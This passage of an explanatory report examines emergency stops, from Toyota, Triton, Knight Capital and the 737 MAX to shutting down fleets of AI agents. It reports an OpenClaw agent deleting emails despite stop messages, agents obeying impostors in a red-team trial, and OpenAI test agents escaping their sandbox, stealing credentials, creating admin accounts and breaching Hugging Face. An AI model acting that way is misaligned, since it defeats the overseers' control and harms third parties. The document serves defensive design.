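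Software experts hired by people suing Toyota later examined the code in more detail. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma jury considered a 2007 crash in which a 2005 Camry sped out of control, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an engineer who had studied the source code, testified that 67 functions had a cyclomatic complexity above 50. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored 146, against the limit of 10 that Watson and McCabe recommend. Philip Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash, criticised the software for having thousands of global variables, which any part of the program can change.

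These figures suggest that the program was very hard to test, but branching scores add little to program size as a guide to faults. Barr's more important claim concerned a single task that calculated the throttle angle and also contained many of the safeguards meant to detect a faulty throttle. He testified that a corrupted bit of memory could stop this task, including its safeguards, while the rest of the program kept running, leaving the throttle open. The watchdog would not detect the failure, because a timer-driven routine would keep resetting it. A second processor had its own check, but Barr said that this could fail to act if the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped.

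In tests on Camrys, deliberately killing the task left the throttle open. Nobody could show that this had happened in Bookout's car, because the corruption that can kill the task doesn't always leave a trace. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages.

The verdict and NASA's finding are compatible. NASA found no evidence of an electronic cause in the cases it studied. The jury had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash, and it had evidence from a longer examination of the code. Barr showed convincingly that the safeguards were not independent of the throttle task, but his case that this had killed anyone was much less convincing.

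Drivers' other ways to stop the car also had hidden dependencies. The brakes were hydraulic and needed no software, but in most petrol cars the engine supplies the vacuum that boosts the driver's force on the pedal. The engine produces little vacuum when the throttle is wide open, so a driver who pumps the pedal can soon use up the stored vacuum.

The Lexus in the San Diego crash had a start button instead of a key, and the driver had to hold it down for about three seconds to switch off the engine while the car was moving. The delay was a sensible way to prevent accidental shutdowns. But a frightened driver may well jab at the button repeatedly instead of holding it, and at 100 miles an hour the car travels about 130 metres in three seconds. Pressing the button also only signalled a computer to switch off the engine, whereas turning off a traditional key breaks the ignition circuit.

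After the 2011 findings, NHTSA planned to propose rules that would standardise keyless ignition and require a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake. An override helps when the pedal is trapped, but it would not help in the failure that Barr described if the override ran in the software task that had stopped running.

### Stop messages that went to the agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the conversation to make room. This lost her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

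*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) describes the screenshots Yue published. At 6:01 pm she wrote "Do not do that" from her phone, then "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the program there. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The account of the incident rests almost entirely on what Yue posted.

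OpenClaw did have a stop outside the model. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness compared each message with the command "/stop" and six single words, including "stop" and "abort", and ended the run only on an exact match. If Yue's version used this list, the harness passed all three of her messages to the model as ordinary conversation, and stopping depended on how the model responded. PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) reports a reply telling her that "stop" on its own would have worked. Of the methods she tried, only ending the program worked, but it was probably not the only one available.

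The developers soon expanded the list, first adding "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but the tests for that change still required the harness to ignore "do not do that". They later added that phrase too, along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). They had reason to be cautious, because people also use such phrases in ordinary conversation, and a longer list means more accidental stops. But someone in a panic may still type something that is not on even a long list.

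OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* says that, by default, other messages sent during a run still go to the model, which reads them at its next turn. The page advises users to ask the agent to end any background process it has started, which works only if the agent complies.

With a large stop button in the app that sent a fixed signal to the harness, the user would not have to word a stop command, but the button would still fail if the harness froze. Yue could instead have revoked the agent's access in her email provider's account settings, probably from her phone. This method depends on neither the model nor the harness. It is slower than pressing a button, so a user who wants to rely on it should find the setting before giving an agent access to an inbox.

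### An attack on the safety controllers

The calculations for two channels treat failures as accidents. An attacker can deliberately disable the stop and then cause the emergency that needs it.

In 2017, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers were separate from the computers that ran the plant and were designed to shut it down if pressure or temperature became dangerous. Each controller ran its program on three processors and compared the results, so one faulty processor could not cause or prevent a shutdown.

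Engineers programmed the safety controllers from a workstation that the intruders could reach through the network. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. This let the intruders' malware, known as Triton, load its own code into the controllers. In August 2017 a check between the processors failed and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. Nobody outside the group knows for certain what the intruders planned next, but control of the safety system could have let them block a shutdown during a dangerous fault.

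The three processors did not protect against the intruders' code, because the intruders could load it into all of them. The fail-safe design did help, since the controllers stopped the plant when they found an inconsistency, but the intruders could have avoided the shutdown with more careful programming.

An attack of this kind also violates the assumption in Littlewood and Rushby's bound that the backup's perfection is fixed, because an intruder who can rewrite the backup can make it imperfect after the assessors have finished. The bound therefore applies only while nobody can change the backup without physical access. A key switch in the locked position provides some of that protection, and a mechanical pressure-relief valve has no program to rewrite.

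For an AI agent, the equivalent is to keep the stop's code, settings and credentials out of reach of every account the agent can use. This protects against an outsider who takes over the agent and against an agent that might interfere with its own stop. The owner can test this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to disable the stop.

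## Letting a person notice, decide and act in time

A stop in perfect working order is no use if the operator presses it too late. Each step in a stop takes time. Where harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is roughly

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to signal + time to halt)

The agent that paid suppliers from an out-of-date list sent £8,000 a minute to the wrong accounts. Suppose the employee who stopped it after 30 minutes took 28 minutes to notice, 90 seconds to decide and 30 seconds to find and press the button. By then the agent had sent £240,000. A button that was easier to find and press could have saved at most £4,000 of it, while an alarm after two minutes would have saved £208,000.

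Other harm happens all at once, when a deadline passes. The water tank's new pump raises the level by 6.7 percentage points a minute, so an alarm at 90 per cent leaves the caretaker 90 seconds to reach the switch. If the walk takes two minutes, the tank overflows no matter how reliable the switch is. When the four times add up to more than the time available, the designer has to make the stop automatic or slow the process.

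### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and this account follows its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

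Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the function again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending smaller orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

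Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account whose contents included trades the systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new trades were coming from.

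An automatic limit would have detected the problem almost immediately. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, so the total had grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The rate was probably lower at first, when only one server was at fault, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds.

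Knight also lost time deciding what to do. It had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common remedy, but incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

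The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This seems the most useful lesson of the case, because people can see that something is wrong long before they find the fault, and seeing it is enough to justify a stop. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million. That figure is rough, because the attempted repair made the trading worse and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares.

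### Limits and kill functions in trading

Knight was already subject to a US rule on market access. As the SEC describes it, the rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made, and it was not connected to the router. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

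The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, require an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

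Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades or stop the software from sending new orders. Knight's router kept sending orders and exchanges kept executing them, so cancelling only the waiting orders would have done little. A firm in that position also has to block new orders, preferably at a point outside the faulty router.

Supervisors have since found weaknesses in how banks carry out such rules. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that it had no limit that would reject the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without scrolling through all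 its warnings. The bank's staff were also slow to escalate alerts from its monitoring. This was nearly ten years after Knight's failure, and although the warnings appeared on the right screen, they did not lead anyone to stop the order before any shares were sold.

Companies that run AI agents can now buy a similar function. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a tool that, according to CrowdStrike, lets security staff stop an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A partial answer, suggested by the EU's tracing requirement, is to record which agent took each action and on whose behalf.

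### The 737 MAX cut-out switches

Using the correct stop control can also take away a person's means of recovery. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Pilots could override it with electric trim switches on their control wheels, which moved the tail back. They could also disable it with two cut-out switches, but these disconnected the electric trim switches too.

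On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board, and one of its two sensors began to give a false reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the sequence in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.
2. About three seconds later, the captain used electric trim to undo part of the movement.
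3. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS acted again. He countered this second movement in full, but the aircraft was still out of balance, with its nose tending down.
4. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and then used them.

The stop prevented MCAS from moving the tail any further, but the tail stayed where it was, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. They could now move the tail only by turning a wheel by hand. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes the cockpit recording, in which both pilots strained at the wheel and remarked that it was not working. At high speed the air presses so hard on the tail that turning the wheel can take more strength than a pilot has.

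About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, so the switches were probably no longer in the cut-out position. MCAS acted again five seconds later and the aircraft dived. Everyone on board died. The procedure was to leave the switches in cut-out for the rest of the flight, and the NTSB later said the evidence did not show why the crew had moved them back, according to FlightGlobal. A plausible reason is that they wanted to use the electric trim again.

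On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 with a similar sensor fault, the captain used the same switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times with electric trim before losing control, and all 189 people on board died.

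Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and act immediately to correct it. Its pilots tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but they did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The NTSB points out that the false reading also set off alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes, and a stall warning that shook the control column, none of which the tests included. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that what these crews experienced did not match the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval.

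Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that the assumed reaction time was four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten. The movement lasts nine seconds, so a pilot who reacts after four stops it before halfway, while one who reacts after ten has to undo all of it.

Designers should measure operators' reaction times in the conditions the fault would create, with every alarm it would set off. They should also check what the operator can still control after pressing the stop. A switch that cut off only the automatic commands would have left the Ethiopian crew their electric trim, but it would not have helped if the electric trim itself had been faulty. A designer may therefore need to provide both that switch and one that cuts off the electric trim entirely.

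### Stops that nobody uses

The MAX crews tried to act, but Perez describes a case in which bystanders never used the stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Some tried to pull him free, but none pressed the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The button was simple, easy to press and available to anyone, so the riders either did not notice it or did not decide to press it.

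Training does not ensure that people will use a stop when the rules call for it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around) if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of such unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a safe landing, so crews probably learn that continuing is reasonable. Some of these decisions may have been sound, because a go-around uses fuel and time and has risks of its own. Even so, a designer who assumes that trained people will always follow such rules could be wrong by a wide margin.

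The largest body of evidence on AI systems comes from Perez, who had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 reports of harm or near harm in the AI Incident Database. The models worked separately, following the same written instructions. They first removed reports in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been possible. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

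In 972 of the incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, no means of stopping it was in place, though one was possible in principle. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs acting in real time. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

Perez emphasises the missing stops, but his counts also allow a comparison of missing and unused ones by type of system. Subtracting the missing stops from the incidents without a stop gives the following:

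| Type of system | Incidents without a stop | Stop missing | Stop available but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output only | 728 | 538 | 190 (26%) |
| Assists a human decision | 162 | 59 | 103 (64%) |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 82 | 35 | 47 (57%) |

Among systems that act on their own, including driverless cars, robots and software agents, cases where a way to stop the system existed but went unused outnumbered cases where there was none. Adding more ways to stop these systems would therefore address less than half of these cases.

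The classifications behind the table are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was possible in only about 60 per cent. The second figure corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five of them. "Available" includes legal powers as well as switches, so not all of the 47 incidents involved an unused switch.

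The database collects reports of harm, so it seldom includes cases where an operator stopped a system before it hurt anyone. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often stops fail either.

### Attention and trust in automation

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It is especially a problem for people supervising reliable software, because they wait longer between failures.

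Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events, and others did not. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, volunteers with the aid missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without it. The volunteers were students, not pilots, but the gap is large. It means that a person who relies on a monitor is most likely to miss what the monitor misses, so the two are not independent safeguards.

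A designer can reduce the need for vigilance by having a program compare the system's behaviour with fixed limits and alert a person when a limit is crossed. The screen should show the limit next to the current value, which Knight's screen did not do. Shorter monitoring shifts also help. If a person has to approve every action, then after hundreds of harmless requests they may approve the next one without reading it.

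### False alarms and the cost of a false stop

An earlier alarm gives a person more time but usually means more false alarms. To give the tank's caretaker three minutes, the alarm would have to sound at 80 per cent full. The pump normally runs until the tank is 90 per cent full, so the alarm would sound every time the tank filled, and the caretaker would soon ignore it.

Rare failures make this worse. Suppose an agent carries out 20,000 tasks a day and two of them go seriously wrong. A monitor catches 90 per cent of serious failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tasks. It then raises about 200 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours a day.

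How sure a person should be before pressing the stop depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the trouble is real, L the harm that an immediate stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the employee watching the payment agent doubts the list of accounts and needs ten minutes to check it. In that time the agent would send £80,000, all of which might be lost. If a pause costs £500 in delays, it is worthwhile when the chance that the list is wrong exceeds 500/80,500, or about 0.6 per cent, so the employee should pause the agent on almost any reasonable doubt and check afterwards. If the only available stop ends the program and leaves records that cost £20,000 to reconcile, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. People can therefore act earlier and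 on weaker evidence when a pause costs little.

The person deciding whether to stop a system may have different incentives from the organisation. An employee who halts a payment run unnecessarily may have to explain it to a manager, while one who waits ten minutes to be sure will rarely be blamed. For this reason, many airlines promise not to penalise pilots for abandoning a landing and going around. The owner of an automated system can likewise promise in writing not to penalise staff for stopping it, and specify when they must stop it before investigating.

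### Who may stop the system

Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and a needless stop usually does little harm. Where a needless stop is expensive or dangerous, the owner has to let only people who can judge the situation stop the system, and make sure that one of them is always within reach. Fewer people should usually be allowed to restart a system than to stop it, since a hasty restart can bring the danger back.

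The US Department of Defense has such rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023. One of its principles is that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Trained operators need an interface that is easy to understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. This last requirement is valuable because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The directive does not specify how quickly an operator must be able to deactivate a weapon, so this is decided for each design.

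Software that takes orders by message also has to establish who sent them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break agents built with OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

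A researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID number, detected the deception and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the false name. Shapira and colleagues write in one place that the agent complied with an order to shut down, and in another that it began preparing to. The impostor also got it to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

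Another researcher got an agent to agree to leave the server without impersonating anyone. The agent had published the names of this researcher and others without their consent, and the researcher rejected each remedy it offered until it agreed to leave. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept answering when new people wrote to it because it had no way to block messages. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. Anyone persuasive enough could get the model to say it would stop, but saying so did not end the agent's activity.

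Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of weaknesses, so the trial doesn't estimate how often agents obey impostors. It does show why a model should not be responsible for checking who is giving an order. They suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare the IDs. It would be safer for the harness to check the sender's account and act on the command before the model sees it.

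Checking identity takes time, however, which leaves less time to act. At Knight's average rate of loss, a two-minute search for a password would have cost $20 million. Toyota drivers faced a similar delay when they had to hold down the start button for three seconds to switch off the engine, a requirement meant to prevent accidental stops. Identifying the operator in advance can save this time, for example by putting the stop button in a locked control room or keeping a phone logged in to the shutdown control.

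The owner can also require less proof for less harmful commands. A pause might need only a recognised account, while restarting the agent, deleting its memory or changing its administrator would need a second person or a security key. An impostor who stole the account could then interrupt the agent's work, but could not erase its records or lock out its owner. This would suit the payment agent but not a pump that supplies a sprinkler, because an intruder could do serious harm just by stopping the pump.

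## Stopping agents that run on many machines

An employee who notices trouble early and has the authority to act may still not know where to send the shutdown command. A company's agents can run on dozens of rented servers, use a model hosted by another firm and start further agents to share the work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that there is no single off switch. The owner has to cut such a system off in several places, because stopping one part leaves others running.

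### Where to cut an agent off

Imagine a company with 200 agents that handle customers' orders. Tasks wait in a queue, from which idle agents take their next job. An agent with a large task can start sub-agents, which are further agents that do part of it. The company could make any of these cuts:

| Where to cut | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model service, which runs the model | New decisions | Commands already under way, and agents that switch to another model |
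| Harness, which carries out the model's decisions | That agent's cycle of decisions and actions | Programs it started, and sub-agents on other machines |
| Credentials | Access to the accounts they open | Work on the agent's own machine, and access through other credentials |
| Network | Contact with other systems | Work inside the machine, and instructions that other systems have accepted |
| Task queue | The supply of new tasks | Tasks that agents have already taken |
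| Sub-agents | The work they were doing | The parent agent, which may start replacements |
| Hardware | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines |

Every agent needs a model, so cutting off access to it can stop all the agents from making new decisions, but it doesn't stop scripts that are already running. For example, if the model has written a script that cancels 5,000 orders and the harness has started it, the script will keep running without the model. Some harnesses also switch to a second provider when the first stops responding, to keep the service running during an outage, so the company has to block both providers.

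The task queue can restart work that the company has stopped. Many queues give a task to another worker if the first one disappears without reporting that it has finished. This protects against crashes, but ending 160 agents can also put their unfinished tasks back in the queue for the remaining agents. The company therefore has to close the queue before it ends the agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that some systems create sub-agents on their own. The company can easily miss these sub-agents, and it cannot stop agents it does not know about. One remedy is a harness that, before starting any sub-agent, registers it and gives it a permit that expires when its parent's permit does. The company can then stop the parent and all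 its sub-agents, including those on other machines, by no longer renewing the parent's permit.

If a network block covers all of a machine's traffic, the operator can no longer receive its logs or send it a stop command, and the agent can go on altering local files. The block should therefore leave open one connection for logs and commands, which the agent cannot use for anything else.

### A sensible order

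For the order-handling agents, the company could stop everything in this order:

1. Block outgoing actions at the network or at a gateway through which all of them pass.
2. Close the task queue and turn off anything that starts or restarts agents.
3. Stop renewing permits and begin revoking credentials.
4. Tell every harness to stop its agent and any programs or sub-agents it started.
5. Copy the machines' memory, disks and logs.
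6. Shut the machines down.
7. Look for new requests at the model service and the gateway.

The block comes first because it also works on agents that nobody has listed, and it leaves the evidence on their machines intact. It may leave some transactions half finished, so staff still have to reconcile the company's records. Revocation starts before the harnesses stop because it can take many minutes to work. The last step matters because an overlooked agent will probably keep calling the model, so a list of who is still calling it is better evidence of what is still running than a list of agents that acknowledged the command.

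Without the second step, the stop may last only seconds. Servers often run a supervisor, a program that restarts anything that crashes, and cloud services can replace a lost machine automatically. Neither can distinguish a deliberate stop from a breakdown unless somebody records that the stop was deliberate. The company can keep a "stopped" marker in an account that the agents cannot change, and have each harness check it before starting. A harness that can't read the marker should not start. An outage of the system that stores the marker would then prevent agents from starting. That is tolerable for order handling, but not for a service that people need without interruption.

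Logs need protection before any incident, because deleting a rented machine often deletes its disk too. Harnesses should continuously copy their logs to an account where agents can add entries but not alter or remove them. Each agent also needs its own credential. If all 200 share one, the logs show each action but not which agent took it, and the owner can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other 199.

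### The cost of missing a fifth of the agents

Suppose the 200 agents each take 6 actions a minute, for a combined 1,200 a minute, and a faulty instruction reaches them at 9:00. An employee notices and decides to stop them at 9:15, after they have taken 18,000 actions. The company has no gateway, so the employee relies on a command to the harnesses.

Within 30 seconds, 160 agents halt, after at most 480 more actions. The command misses the other 40. Of these, 25 are sub-agents that nobody registered, and 15 run on a server that has lost contact with the control program. They act until their credentials expire:

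| Credentials expire after | Actions by the 160 that halt | Actions by the 40 missed | Total after the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 480 | 14,400 | 14,880 |
| 5 minutes | 480 | 1,200 | 1,680 |

With hour-long credentials, the missed fifth of the agents takes 97 per cent of the actions that follow the command. These are worst cases, in which every agent renewed its credential just before 9:15. If the renewals were spread evenly over the hour, the credentials of the 40 missed agents would have half an hour left on average, and those agents would take about 7,200 actions. Expiry limits the missed agents only if the service that issues the credentials refuses to renew theirs.

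Cutting the credentials' lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 prevents 13,200 actions. Noticing and deciding in 5 minutes instead of 15 prevents 12,000, so the two improvements have about the same effect. Once the company has shortened the credentials' lifetime, though, most of the remaining harm happens before anyone presses the button.

A gateway that blocked all 200 agents within ten seconds would allow only 200 actions after the command. It would also block the unregistered sub-agents, unless they had another way to reach the order system.

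### How long a revoked credential keeps working

An owner who cannot wait for a credential to expire can revoke it, but the credential often keeps working for a while after the screen shows it as revoked. Large cloud services keep permission records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido measured the delay for one common type of key. He created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Over ten trials, deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another, so a single rejected request does not prove that a key has stopped working. Google told users in its console that a deleted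 key could no longer make requests.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as an urgent bug, so the delay may since have fallen. Other Google credentials already stopped working much sooner. Newer keys for its Gemini models took about a minute, and service account keys, which identify programs, took about five seconds. Leon also notes that another researcher found a four-second delay at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. AWS warns that permission changes can take several seconds or longer.

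Microsoft's continuous access evaluation system signals services to stop accepting a disabled account's temporary credentials, or tokens. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Before it added the system to Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, a disabled user could keep access for up to an hour, until the token expired (Wong, 2025).

The table applies these delays to the 40 missed agents, which take 240 actions a minute between them:

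| Credential | Delay | Actions by the 40 agents |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key, measured | 4 seconds | 16 |
| Google service account key, measured | 5 seconds | 20 |
| Newer Gemini key, measured | 1 minute | 240 |
| Microsoft token, maximum according to Microsoft | 15 minutes | 3,600 |
| Google API key, median measured | 16 minutes | 3,840 |
| Google API key, longest measured | 23 minutes | 5,520 |
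| Azure DevOps token before the change, maximum | 60 minutes | 14,400 |

The counts for Google API keys are somewhat too high, because some requests fail during the delay. Even so, the type of credential can change the harm by a factor of several hundred, and owners often choose a credential for convenience without knowing how quickly it can be revoked.

Fast revocation may also not cover the accounts that agents use. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that, for programs, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, one of the company's interfaces to its services. The feature also excludes managed identities, which agents running on Azure may well use. Azure issues these identities to programs so that nobody has to store a password.

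Some services check permission only once, when a program starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit such an out-of-date approval. An agent whose permission has been revoked can also keep using the service this way. An owner should find out when each service checks permission, and revoke a spare credential to measure how long access continues. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of a Google API key to take effect, and watching for further use during that time.

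### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that a shutdown can take a long time even at a company with skilled staff and full control of its own machines.

Most of what is known about the shutdown comes from OpenAI's own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the agents later, so the shutdown was outside the scope of that analysis.

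OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet from tests that did not allow it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.

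On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought down a software service they shared. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders in charge of that response had not grasped that agents were coordinating through messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, however, it did notice a warning sign and found the source, so its failure that day was in deciding how to respond.

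Hugging Face detected the break-in itself when its monitoring system linked several security signals. The system uses a language model to separate such signals from routine noise. The company closed the security holes, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

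OpenAI's shutdown began three days after the disclosure (times are in UTC):

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete that administrator account |
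| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from starting anywhere |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had overlooked |

Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents. In that time, agents read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so a longer delay might have put detection at risk as well.

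The administrator account lasted more than seven hours after the stop began. Revoking the credentials an owner issued does not remove accounts that agents created for themselves. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The version that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, which probably explains why staff missed it. An inventory based on traffic will leave out idle copies, which somebody could start using at any time. The search for the last copy took ten days, even though every copy was on OpenAI's own systems.

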